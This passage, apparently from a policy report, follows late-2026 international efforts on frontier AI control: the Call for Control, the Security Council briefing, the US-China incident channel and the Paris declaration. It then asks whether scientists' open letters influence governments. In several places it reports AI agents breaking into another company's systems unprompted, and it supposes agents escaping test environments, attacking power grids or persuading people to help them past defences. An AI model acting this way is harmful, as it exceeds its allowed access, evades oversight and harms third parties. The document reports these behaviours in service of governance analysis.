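The two leaders' views may partly explain the omissions. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), published by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reported Stubb's view that countries could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that cooperation was the best option. Støre thought that the most advanced models had to develop at a pace that kept people in control. A text that had to satisfy both of them and 20 others was unlikely to limit the speed of development.

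On the four-level scale of traction, the Call is official wording. Leaders signed it by name, which makes it look like a political commitment, but they did not promise any specific action. When an NRK interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal changes, he did not really dispute the implied doubt. He answered that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, since a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research.

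### Who signed

The 22 signatories at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Eleven of the countries were European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Ireland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Germany and Spain. The others were Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Nobody signed for a Latin American country.

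On 22 September Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. A country may have joined overnight, or the count may treat Finland's two leaders as two countries. *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) reported that "more than 27 Heads of State and Government" had signed by 24 September. The totals are not fully comparable, because the original 22 include the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, who are not heads of state or government. The coalition clearly grew within days, but exactly how fast is uncertain.

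Stanciuc also listed the major AI powers that had not signed by 22 September: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Britain and France may have stayed out because they had their own plans. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject.

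However, the coalition extended beyond the West. Kazakhstan supported it and had also helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, so a government could evidently support both.

### Trump's rejection

In the week of Guterres's press conference, Trump called threats that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "sick conspiracy". He rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his General Assembly speech on 22 September. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) contrasted his enthusiasm with the other leaders' demands. A year earlier, he had proposed international verification of the ban on biological weapons to the Assembly.

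The word "hoax" goes further than the administration's usual case, which rested mainly on sovereignty and innovation. It is also hard to reconcile with Trump's June order on examining frontier models. But that order concerned security threats such as cyberattacks, and Trump may have believed in those threats but not in the warnings about human survival.

### The Security Council session of 23 September

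France, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, convened ministers to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The Council had debated AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

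The speakers from outside government were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to the Associated Press report *Tech leaders to UN* (AsiaOne, 2026). Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The developers also warned that AI could concentrate power in too few hands, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* in Hürriyet Daily News.

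Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). He described AI beyond human control as a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). The phrase plainly expresses the shared-threat framing, which he had also presented to the Council the year before. This time, the heads of two leading American laboratories supported him, while the American government's representative at the same meeting rejected the kind of international rules they wanted.

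Governments differed on both the danger and the remedy. The table draws on the Associated Press and two reports from Xinhua, China's state news agency: *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026).

| Country and speaker | What worried the speaker | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| United States: Michael Kratsios, science adviser | A pause, or new structures of global governance | Allies and partners to share in the benefits of American AI |
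| China: Fu Cong, ambassador | Exclusive technology blocs, "digital hegemony", terrorist misuse, an AI arms race | Open-source models, and a global framework with the UN as the main channel |
| Britain: Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | AI accidents, and companies that cannot prevent disaster alone | Transparent companies and a single set of global standards, pursued through the G20 |
| France: Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Capabilities growing faster than people's ability to assess and control them | Common rules, stronger safeguards and a global mechanism within the UN |

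Kratsios said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI or to constrain it with new global structures. Unlike Trump, he did not call the danger a hoax in his reported remarks. He also accepted that countries would talk about AI, provided the talks did not "drift toward global governance". That position allowed for direct talks with China, whose president was on his way to Washington.

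Fu sounded more cooperative, but his speech was weaker on loss of control than Xi Jinping's had been in July. In Xinhua's detailed account, he asked for people to keep the final decision only when he discussed military AI. He did call for better regulation and emergency response to AI's "inherent and secondary" risks. Those categories come from China's safety framework, which covers loss of control. Much of the rest of the speech was about access to AI, which Fu called the common wealth of humanity and said must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He and Kratsios were in effect competing for the same audience, Kratsios with American products and Fu with Chinese open models.

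Miliband and Barrot both accepted the companies' warning. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," Miliband said. He and Barrot differed over where to act. The G20 is small and includes the United States, China and India, so an agreement there would cover most of the countries that matter for frontier AI, but it would leave most countries without a say. The UN's consensus texts on AI had been weak because the UN includes everyone.

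Russia's deputy ambassador took a position between these two camps. Shang and Tan reported that he said the first task was to keep AI's functions under human control, but that each state should decide on its own controls. Russia thus acknowledged more of the danger than the United States did, but similarly wanted states to deal with it themselves.

The session was a briefing, and its value was in publicizing the warning. A binding Council resolution would need the consent of both the United States and China, since each has a veto.

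### Welcome but not enough

Campaigners praised the Call for Control but immediately said it was too weak. On 24 September, Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the week's support for action inspiring, but wanted every country to halt recursive self-improvement and make executives criminally liable if their systems caused significant harm.

Four days later his colleague Brakel praised the leaders' proposal for an international institution, and an offer by Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive to admit on-site inspectors, as an excellent first step. He warned governments not to give the companies "a liability shield" in return. The worry is reasonable, because a company that passed an official inspection could argue in court that it had done all the law required. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in verification hardware so that the United States and China could later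 reach an agreement.

He exaggerated when he claimed that heads of state were recognising "for the first time" that companies could not manage the risks alone. President Biden's 2023 order had already required developers to report their test results, which would have been unnecessary if Biden had trusted them to manage the risks alone.

The most specific reply to the Call came on 24 September from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on AI safety alongside UN events. Their statement welcomed the Call and asked more governments to join it. Its main demand was that governments limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The companies already had thresholds for this danger, but they set, measured and judged these themselves. The three groups wanted governments to turn them into a common threshold that outsiders would verify.

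The statement also filled several of the gaps in the Call. Developers would have to satisfy an independent authority that their most capable systems were safe, even for use inside the company. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. Companies would have to investigate serious incidents quickly and publicly, and governments would prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down. The organisations wanted negotiations to open immediately on thresholds and on an authority to verify them.

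This was a change of approach for CeSIA and The Future Society, which had organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines a year earlier. They had left every specific red line out of that text because they feared losing signatories. The new statement included one. By 28 September it had far fewer supporters than the 2025 call, with 22 organisations and nine individuals, most of them already working on AI. The difference may only reflect the short time available, but it is also consistent with the organisers' earlier fear.

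The new statement still did not specify how much automation would be too much, so a government could accept the demand in principle and then spend years negotiating the limit.

At a meeting that AI Safety Connect held at UN headquarters, Bengio said that serious danger arises when a system has a goal its makers did not intend, is capable enough to pursue it, and operates in surroundings that let it act. He said that if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved the problem of unintended goals, it was "almost certain" that some systems would get through any defences, for example by persuading a person to help them. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reported his conclusion that cybersecurity, monitoring and rules about release could not be enough. The leaders' Call consisted mostly of such measures. A limit on recursive self-improvement would not correct a system's goals either,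 but it would give researchers more time to learn how to do so.

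## What governments agreed in late 2026

Within three days of the Security Council's session on frontier AI, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. In November, six governments and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris on testing the most capable models, and Britain proposed a wider agreement for 2027. All of these were political promises, most of them about talking, testing and reporting, and few ruled anything out.

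### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no legal force, and neither side explained how the other could verify compliance.

Talks on AI did not resume under President Trump until 2026. When he visited China in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) listed the planned topics as the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions that competition had caused.

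On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

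Trade negotiators have the authority to make an offer, which the scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety lacked. But the negotiators are not AI specialists, and in trade talks either side could treat safety as one more thing to exchange for lower tariffs.

Xi's visit to Washington ended on 26 September. The White House published its announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

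| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The American name for the dialogue is misleading, because the two governments had not agreed to discuss machines that outperform all humans. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had begun calling the whole technology "super intelligence", including programs that recommend films. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides would use the new term, but the State Council kept the old one. Campaigners had long wanted governments to talk about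 superintelligence, but under the White House's usage, their proposed ban on it would mean a ban on all AI.

### What an incident channel could do

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory during a test and started breaking into Chinese power companies, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American computers and might retaliate. A quick message saying that it was an accident, with technical details to help stop the agents, could prevent retaliation. Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue similarly, as guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

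The two governments left most practical questions open. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to report. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

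A government can pass on only what it knows, and Trump's June order let American companies decide whether to give officials early access to their models. An honest report would also show a rival what the newest models can do, so a laboratory that had lost control of an unusually capable system would have the strongest reason to keep quiet, even though its warning would be the most important.

The channel is a smaller version of the emergency network that scientists proposed in Venice in 2024. It connects only two governments and does not require either to take precautions. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

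CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. That assessment is fair, because officials who already know one another will find it easier to deal with an emergency, even if they have agreed on little else.

China did not want the arrangement to replace the UN. When asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). For Washington, direct talks had the advantage of creating no global body.

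### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

The next day Bessent announced something different, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

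The understanding covers more than the 2024 statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it may require less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. For instance, someone might take ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by a machine. Bessent at one point described the understanding as covering any military decision, but at another said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second.

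It is also uncertain how firmly China agreed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, does not mention the military understanding. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", and that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two accounts do not contradict each other, but when only one side has described a promise, the other can easily reinterpret it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

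Xi's wording is broader because it also covers civilian AI. It closely follows his July speech, so it shows that he was willing to raise the subject with Trump in person, not that his position had changed. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Chips and supply chains in the same week

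Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between this and the military understanding, which he considered unrelated to competition.

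On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement to protect AI technology and its supply chains. The United States signed it with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) described the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

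According to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the declaration covers software, raw materials, technical knowledge, ports and energy systems as well as chips. The signatories planned five working groups but did not agree on a common list of controlled technologies or a binding system of export restrictions. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, stressed that they had accepted the security of this technology as a shared responsibility. China's foreign ministry replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed groups around it.

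Helberg's phrase resembles the language of the shared-threat framing, but it refers to a responsibility shared among America's partners, meant chiefly to make them less dependent on China. Several governments were comfortable with both framings. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, which warned that people might not be able to manage the risks in time. A country can reasonably fear both an uncontrollable AI system and a Chinese monopoly on rare minerals, but the remedy for one can make the other harder to deal with. If China is to accept inspections of its data centres, it will want something in return, and access to chips is an obvious thing to ask for.

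### The Paris declaration

The declaration signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 was a joint undertaking by governments, companies and civil-society groups, and it names loss of control. A separate declaration, which more than 60 countries signed there in February 2025, left that out. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the new text and its original signatories.

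| Group | Signatories on 9 November |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

Yoshua Bengio signed for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safer AI. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed less than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

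The signatories described the risks of frontier models as "inherently global" and wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all of them alone. They promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues goals its makers did not intend.

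Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, had accepted the more cautious phrase "unintended issues of control" at Bletchley Park, while only six signed the plainer wording in Paris.

The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing methods and results. This would help countries without their own laboratories. At present, one developer may report how often its model completes a hacking exercise in five attempts while another reports how often its model does so in a hundred, and officials in those countries cannot compare the two. However, the exception for sensitive findings could be large, because developers should not publish in full results such as a test showing that a model can help make a pathogen.

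On accountability, the signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. Those authorities would supervise the companies, and independent experts would evaluate the models. The standards would apply "across the model lifecycle", whereas the September Call had asked for mandatory testing only before deployment.

The weak point of the Paris promise is its phrase about national authorities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are American companies, and the American government did not sign. Its June order on frontier models ruled out mandatory licences, so there may be few federal standards for them to comply with. The French, Dutch and Finnish governments are in a stronger position because the European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of the most capable models sold there. How much the promise affects American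 laboratories will depend largely on rules made elsewhere.

The signatories called for immediate results in incident reporting. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reported a pledge to share warnings about serious incidents. The companies' signatures matter most here because companies will usually know about an incident before any government does. OpenAI, for example, would not have to wait for diplomats to agree on a definition before warning Mistral about a new way for agents to get out of a test environment.

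The original signatories did not include Britain, Germany, Japan, India or the two leading AI powers, nor did they include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Some of the companies that signed have little to do with loss of control, such as Synthesia, which makes videos with artificial presenters. Of the six governments that signed, only France had not already signed the Call for Control. The declaration remained open to others, but on its first day it had far fewer government signatories than the Call, whose terms were less demanding.

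On the four-level scale, the Paris declaration counts as a political commitment because the signatories promised specific actions, such as publishing test results. The US–China incident channel is also a political commitment. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to place because it so far rests on one minister's description. If both governments confirm it, it will be a commitment about how they use their armed forces.

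### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

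The warning is about recursive self-improvement, but most of the remedies involve openness and inspection. A promise of human oversight might imply a limit on self-improvement, depending on how negotiators define oversight. In July, the Nobel laureates' Rome Declaration had more specifically asked governments not to permit fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it.

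The G20 suits the purpose in one respect, since the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either could block the compact or weaken it to phrases like those in the General Assembly's civilian texts. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law devoted to AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. If Britain waits and the talks fail, it will have neither the agreement nor the law. A country that had already passed strict rules would also be better placed to ask others for them.

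### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, the US Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards.
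- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

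Most of these provisions can be justified without a danger to all humanity. A government inspects aircraft and medicines to protect its own citizens, and the same reasoning supports approving a model before release. The liability rule closely fits July's break-ins, since Hugging Face was a third party and nobody had told the agents to attack it. The proposals are easier to defend in Washington because legislators can support them without believing in superintelligence or trusting China.

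The most natural justification for the power to limit the growth of AI capabilities is that progress may become too fast for anyone to control. Critics can object that a country that slows down alone gives its rivals the lead. A national law can deal with dangerous products, but a lasting limit on the speed of progress would be much easier to defend if China accepted one too.

### The deadline for red lines

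The Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement already operating. With less than four weeks left, governments had partly produced some of the elements a working red line needs.

| Element | Closest equivalent in early December 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | A published text and a definition of "involved" |
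| Threshold | The Paris promise of a common evaluation framework; the September Call's idea of capability thresholds | Any agreed number or level of capability |
| Verifier | The Paris promise of independent evaluators under national authorities | An international authority able to check American and Chinese laboratories |
| Consequence | Powers to block models in the bills before Congress | An agreed penalty, or a law that applied one |

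The Call's demand therefore remained unmet. The nearest thing to a prohibition concerned a use of AI, and the two governments gave up very little because military commanders do not want a machine to start a war without orders. The Call's organisers had also suggested red lines against behaviours such as self-replication and unauthorised self-improvement, which would restrict what laboratories may build and could cause a country to lose its lead. Neither the September announcement nor the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting mention these red lines.

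On their website, the organisers had set a lower target for the end of the year: either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers. The Call for Control and the Paris declaration were close in form to such a joint statement. National leaders signed both, and in September they asked states to explore an institution that would set standards and enable verification. But neither text commits its signatories to open negotiations on prohibitions.

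The Assembly was also due to return to AI in nuclear command in 2026, but its resolutions are only recommendations.

Trump and Xi were due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting that year. AsiaOne listed the unfinished business for it as tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

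## Do open letters and joint statements move governments?

In the autumn of 2026, governments wrote about losing control of AI in terms that scientists had been using since 2023. The order of events cannot show that the scientists' appeals moved governments, because the governments might have done the same thing at the same time without them.

It is hard to tell whether a letter influenced a government, partly because campaigners choose their dates. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines timed it for the 2025 General Assembly, as Transformer pointed out, so anything leaders said about AI later that week would have followed the Call even if none of them had read it. Signatories also work in private. Yoshua Bengio signed most of the appeals, but he also briefed the Security Council and co-chaired the UN's scientific panel, and a minister he persuaded there may never have looked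 at a petition. A single event, such as the release of a powerful model, can also prompt both a letter and a policy, and the letter will usually appear first because scientists do not need a cabinet's approval.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It traces a sequence from the extinction statement of May 2023 to the Bletchley Declaration and then the 2024 network of AI safety institutes, and concludes from this sequence that expert warnings "triggered rapid political action". That may be true of Bletchley, but the events would have come in the same order if British officials had been planning a summit all along.

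### Routes and traces

A letter could influence a government in at least five ways, and each should leave different evidence.

| Route | How it would work | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Officials take up a subject they had ignored | They first discuss it after the letter, and mention the letter |
| Legitimacy | Officials who already agree use the signatures to persuade others | Their plans are older than the letter, but their speeches quote it |
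| Wording | Drafters copy a phrase or a mechanism | The official text contains something unusual that the letter had first |
| Public opinion | Voters change their minds and politicians follow | Polls move after the letter and before the policy |
| Coalition | Signatories get to know one another and organise | The same people and groups turn up in later campaigns |

Only an unusual phrase, number or mechanism is good evidence that a government copied from a letter or statement, because a drafter could have found a phrase as common as "human control" anywhere. A missing acknowledgement proves little, since governments prefer to cite one another. Historians of the Cold War can compare officials' public reasons with archives, but the private papers of 2026 are still closed, so conclusions about that year's declarations must be more tentative.

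### What the experiments found

*Conflating scholarly and science communication practices* calls open letters an understudied form of science communication. It examines nine letters on climate change from 2018 and 2019, along with interviews of 13 people who started or helped write them, and finds that they relied on academic habits such as peer review and building a professional community. This is consistent with the idea that letters work by building coalitions, but the study did not measure any effect on governments.

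There is better evidence that officials respond to research when someone shows it to them. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay for the results of evaluation studies, changed their beliefs after seeing them and gave more weight to larger studies. In a separate experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Few studies of this kind can show an effect on real policy. But reminder letters are simple and effective, and no powerful company objects to them, which makes them much easier to adopt than a halt to training a profitable model.

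Other experiments measured the public's response. *Scientists don't need more trust, they need allies* (Sabherwal and Sparkman, 2026) summarised four studies of some 55,000 US residents, covering climate, public health and technology. According to BSPL, the Princeton laboratory where Sabherwal works, the studies were two experiments in which people made more than 40,000 choices between proposals with different backers, a behavioural experiment and a field study on social media. Scientists' endorsement influenced people more than anyone else's, across the political spectrum, but it did not make up for opposition from both government and industry. When citizens and scientists both supported a proposal, participants chose it 71 to 80 per cent of the time.

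Many scientists supported the AI appeals of 2025, but the American government and much of the industry opposed them, which is roughly the losing position in these findings. It therefore makes sense that the campaigners later sought out church leaders and trade unionists. However, the participants chose, donated and spoke up as private citizens, and a government can ignore a popular proposal for years.

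Smaller studies also find that scientists are persuasive messengers, within limits. In *Enlisting the support of trusted sources to tackle policy problems*, an experiment on drug-resistant infections, a policy won more support when scientists proposed it than when the government did. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, participants read about climate protests against offshore drilling. Whether the protest was a legal march or civil disobedience did not affect their support for the drilling policy, and a scientist's involvement did not seem to change how much they trusted him. Telling people that nearly all climate scientists agree changes their beliefs and worry only slightly, and does not directly raise support for public action.

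Famous people can sway large numbers of voters when the voters have an easy way to act. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore compared places where Oprah Winfrey's magazine sold well with places where it did not, and estimated that her support won Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. Prince Harry's admirers had no comparable vote to cast when he signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

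### Four campaigns about weapons

In July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto on nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It asked governments to recognise that such a war might end the human race and to settle their disputes peacefully. No great power gave up war or its nuclear weapons. The manifesto also called on scientists to confer, and its lasting result was a meeting of 22 scientists two years later in the Canadian village of Pugwash.

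The Pugwash conferences provide at least one clear sign of influence on governments. In 1962, Soviet and American participants suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests, and Soviet negotiators took up the idea within months. Such a specific device is much better evidence of influence than a shared phrase about peace. But the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which historians most often connect with Pugwash, did not cover underground tests and so did not need the boxes.

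The chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against nuclear testing in January 1958, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests within three months, and the United States and Britain paused theirs that autumn. The petition probably added to pressure that fallout had created, but there were other causes. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill, so people were already afraid, and the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests when it announced its halt. It resumed testing in 1961. The 1963 test ban treaty came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout, which was the petitioners' main complaint, but those were also the easiest tests to detect.

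The campaign against landmines began in 1992 with six non-governmental organisations, and 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa five years later. In 1996, 15 retired American officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition in the Gulf War, urged President Clinton in an open letter to support a ban. Despite the officers' standing, Clinton did not sign the treaty. The campaign succeeded elsewhere because Canada left the UN talks, where any state could block agreement, and invited willing governments to negotiate separately.

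The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied such campaigns in the 1990s and found that they did best when the issue was bodily harm to vulnerable people and it was obvious who had caused it. A child's loss of a leg to a landmine meets both conditions. Superintelligence met neither in 2025, when the harm was still a prediction.

Autonomous weapons are a more discouraging precedent, because open letters about them have not been followed by a treaty. Thousands of AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in a 2015 letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN in 2017. Neither letter put the subject on the agenda, since governments had been discussing it since 2014, and the 2017 letter welcomed their earlier decision to set up an expert group. The talks took place in a body that works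 by consensus, so member states that were developing the weapons could block a treaty.

The signatories on autonomous weapons were at least as eminent as the landmine campaigners, so eminence does not explain the difference in outcomes. Having a government willing to leave a blocked forum probably mattered more. That route is less useful for superintelligence. A landmine treaty without the great powers still protected people in the countries that joined, but a superintelligence ban without the United States and China would leave everyone exposed to most of the danger. Countries can also leave the landmine treaty, as Finland, a leader of the 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, decided to do in 2025.

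### The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit

The best-documented AI case is the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, because British officials discussed it in public. They were already familiar with the subject. Six days earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Sunak had already raised AI at the G7 summit in Japan, and his government had put £100 million into an AI taskforce. According to TIME, the people who designed the taskforce included Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, who later led negotiations at the UK's AI Safety Summit.

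TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two people with knowledge of the May meeting, who said that Sunak asked the three executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement had not yet been published. Perhaps the executives had signed early and Sunak knew about it, or perhaps the two people later merged separate conversations. At the same meeting, according to TIME, Sunak invited the executives to the November summit. If so, Britain was planning the summit before the statement was published, though perhaps not before Sunak had read it.

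There is plenty of evidence that governments noticed the statement after it was published. Sunak shared it online and said his government was "looking very carefully" at it, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The government announced the summit the following week. The announcement, which Business News Wales reprinted as *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), referred to a warning from "dozens of leading experts" the week before. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement that September in her *2023 State of the Union Address*.

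Sunak quoted it in full a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that people might lose control of AI completely through what some called superintelligence, though he considered this very unlikely and told the public not to lose sleep over it. His reason for acting anyway was that "so many of the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn of these risks". At least in public, he was impressed that the signatories included the people building AI.

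Britain also had a motive unrelated to the statement. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the summit as an effort to put the country at the forefront of dealing with AI's risks. National ambition explains why Sunak wanted to host a summit, but one about jobs or investment could also have served that ambition.

The record therefore gives much stronger support to the idea that joint statements make a concern legitimate than to the idea that they set governments' agendas. Britain would probably have held a summit anyway, but without the statement Sunak would have found it harder to talk about extinction in front of other governments. The statement had less effect on wording outside his speeches, since the Bletchley Declaration mentions catastrophic harm but not extinction.

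There is little evidence that the statement influenced governments by changing public opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement's exact wording, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Neither poll measured opinion before the statement, so they cannot show that it changed anyone's mind.

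### Tracing the wording of 2026

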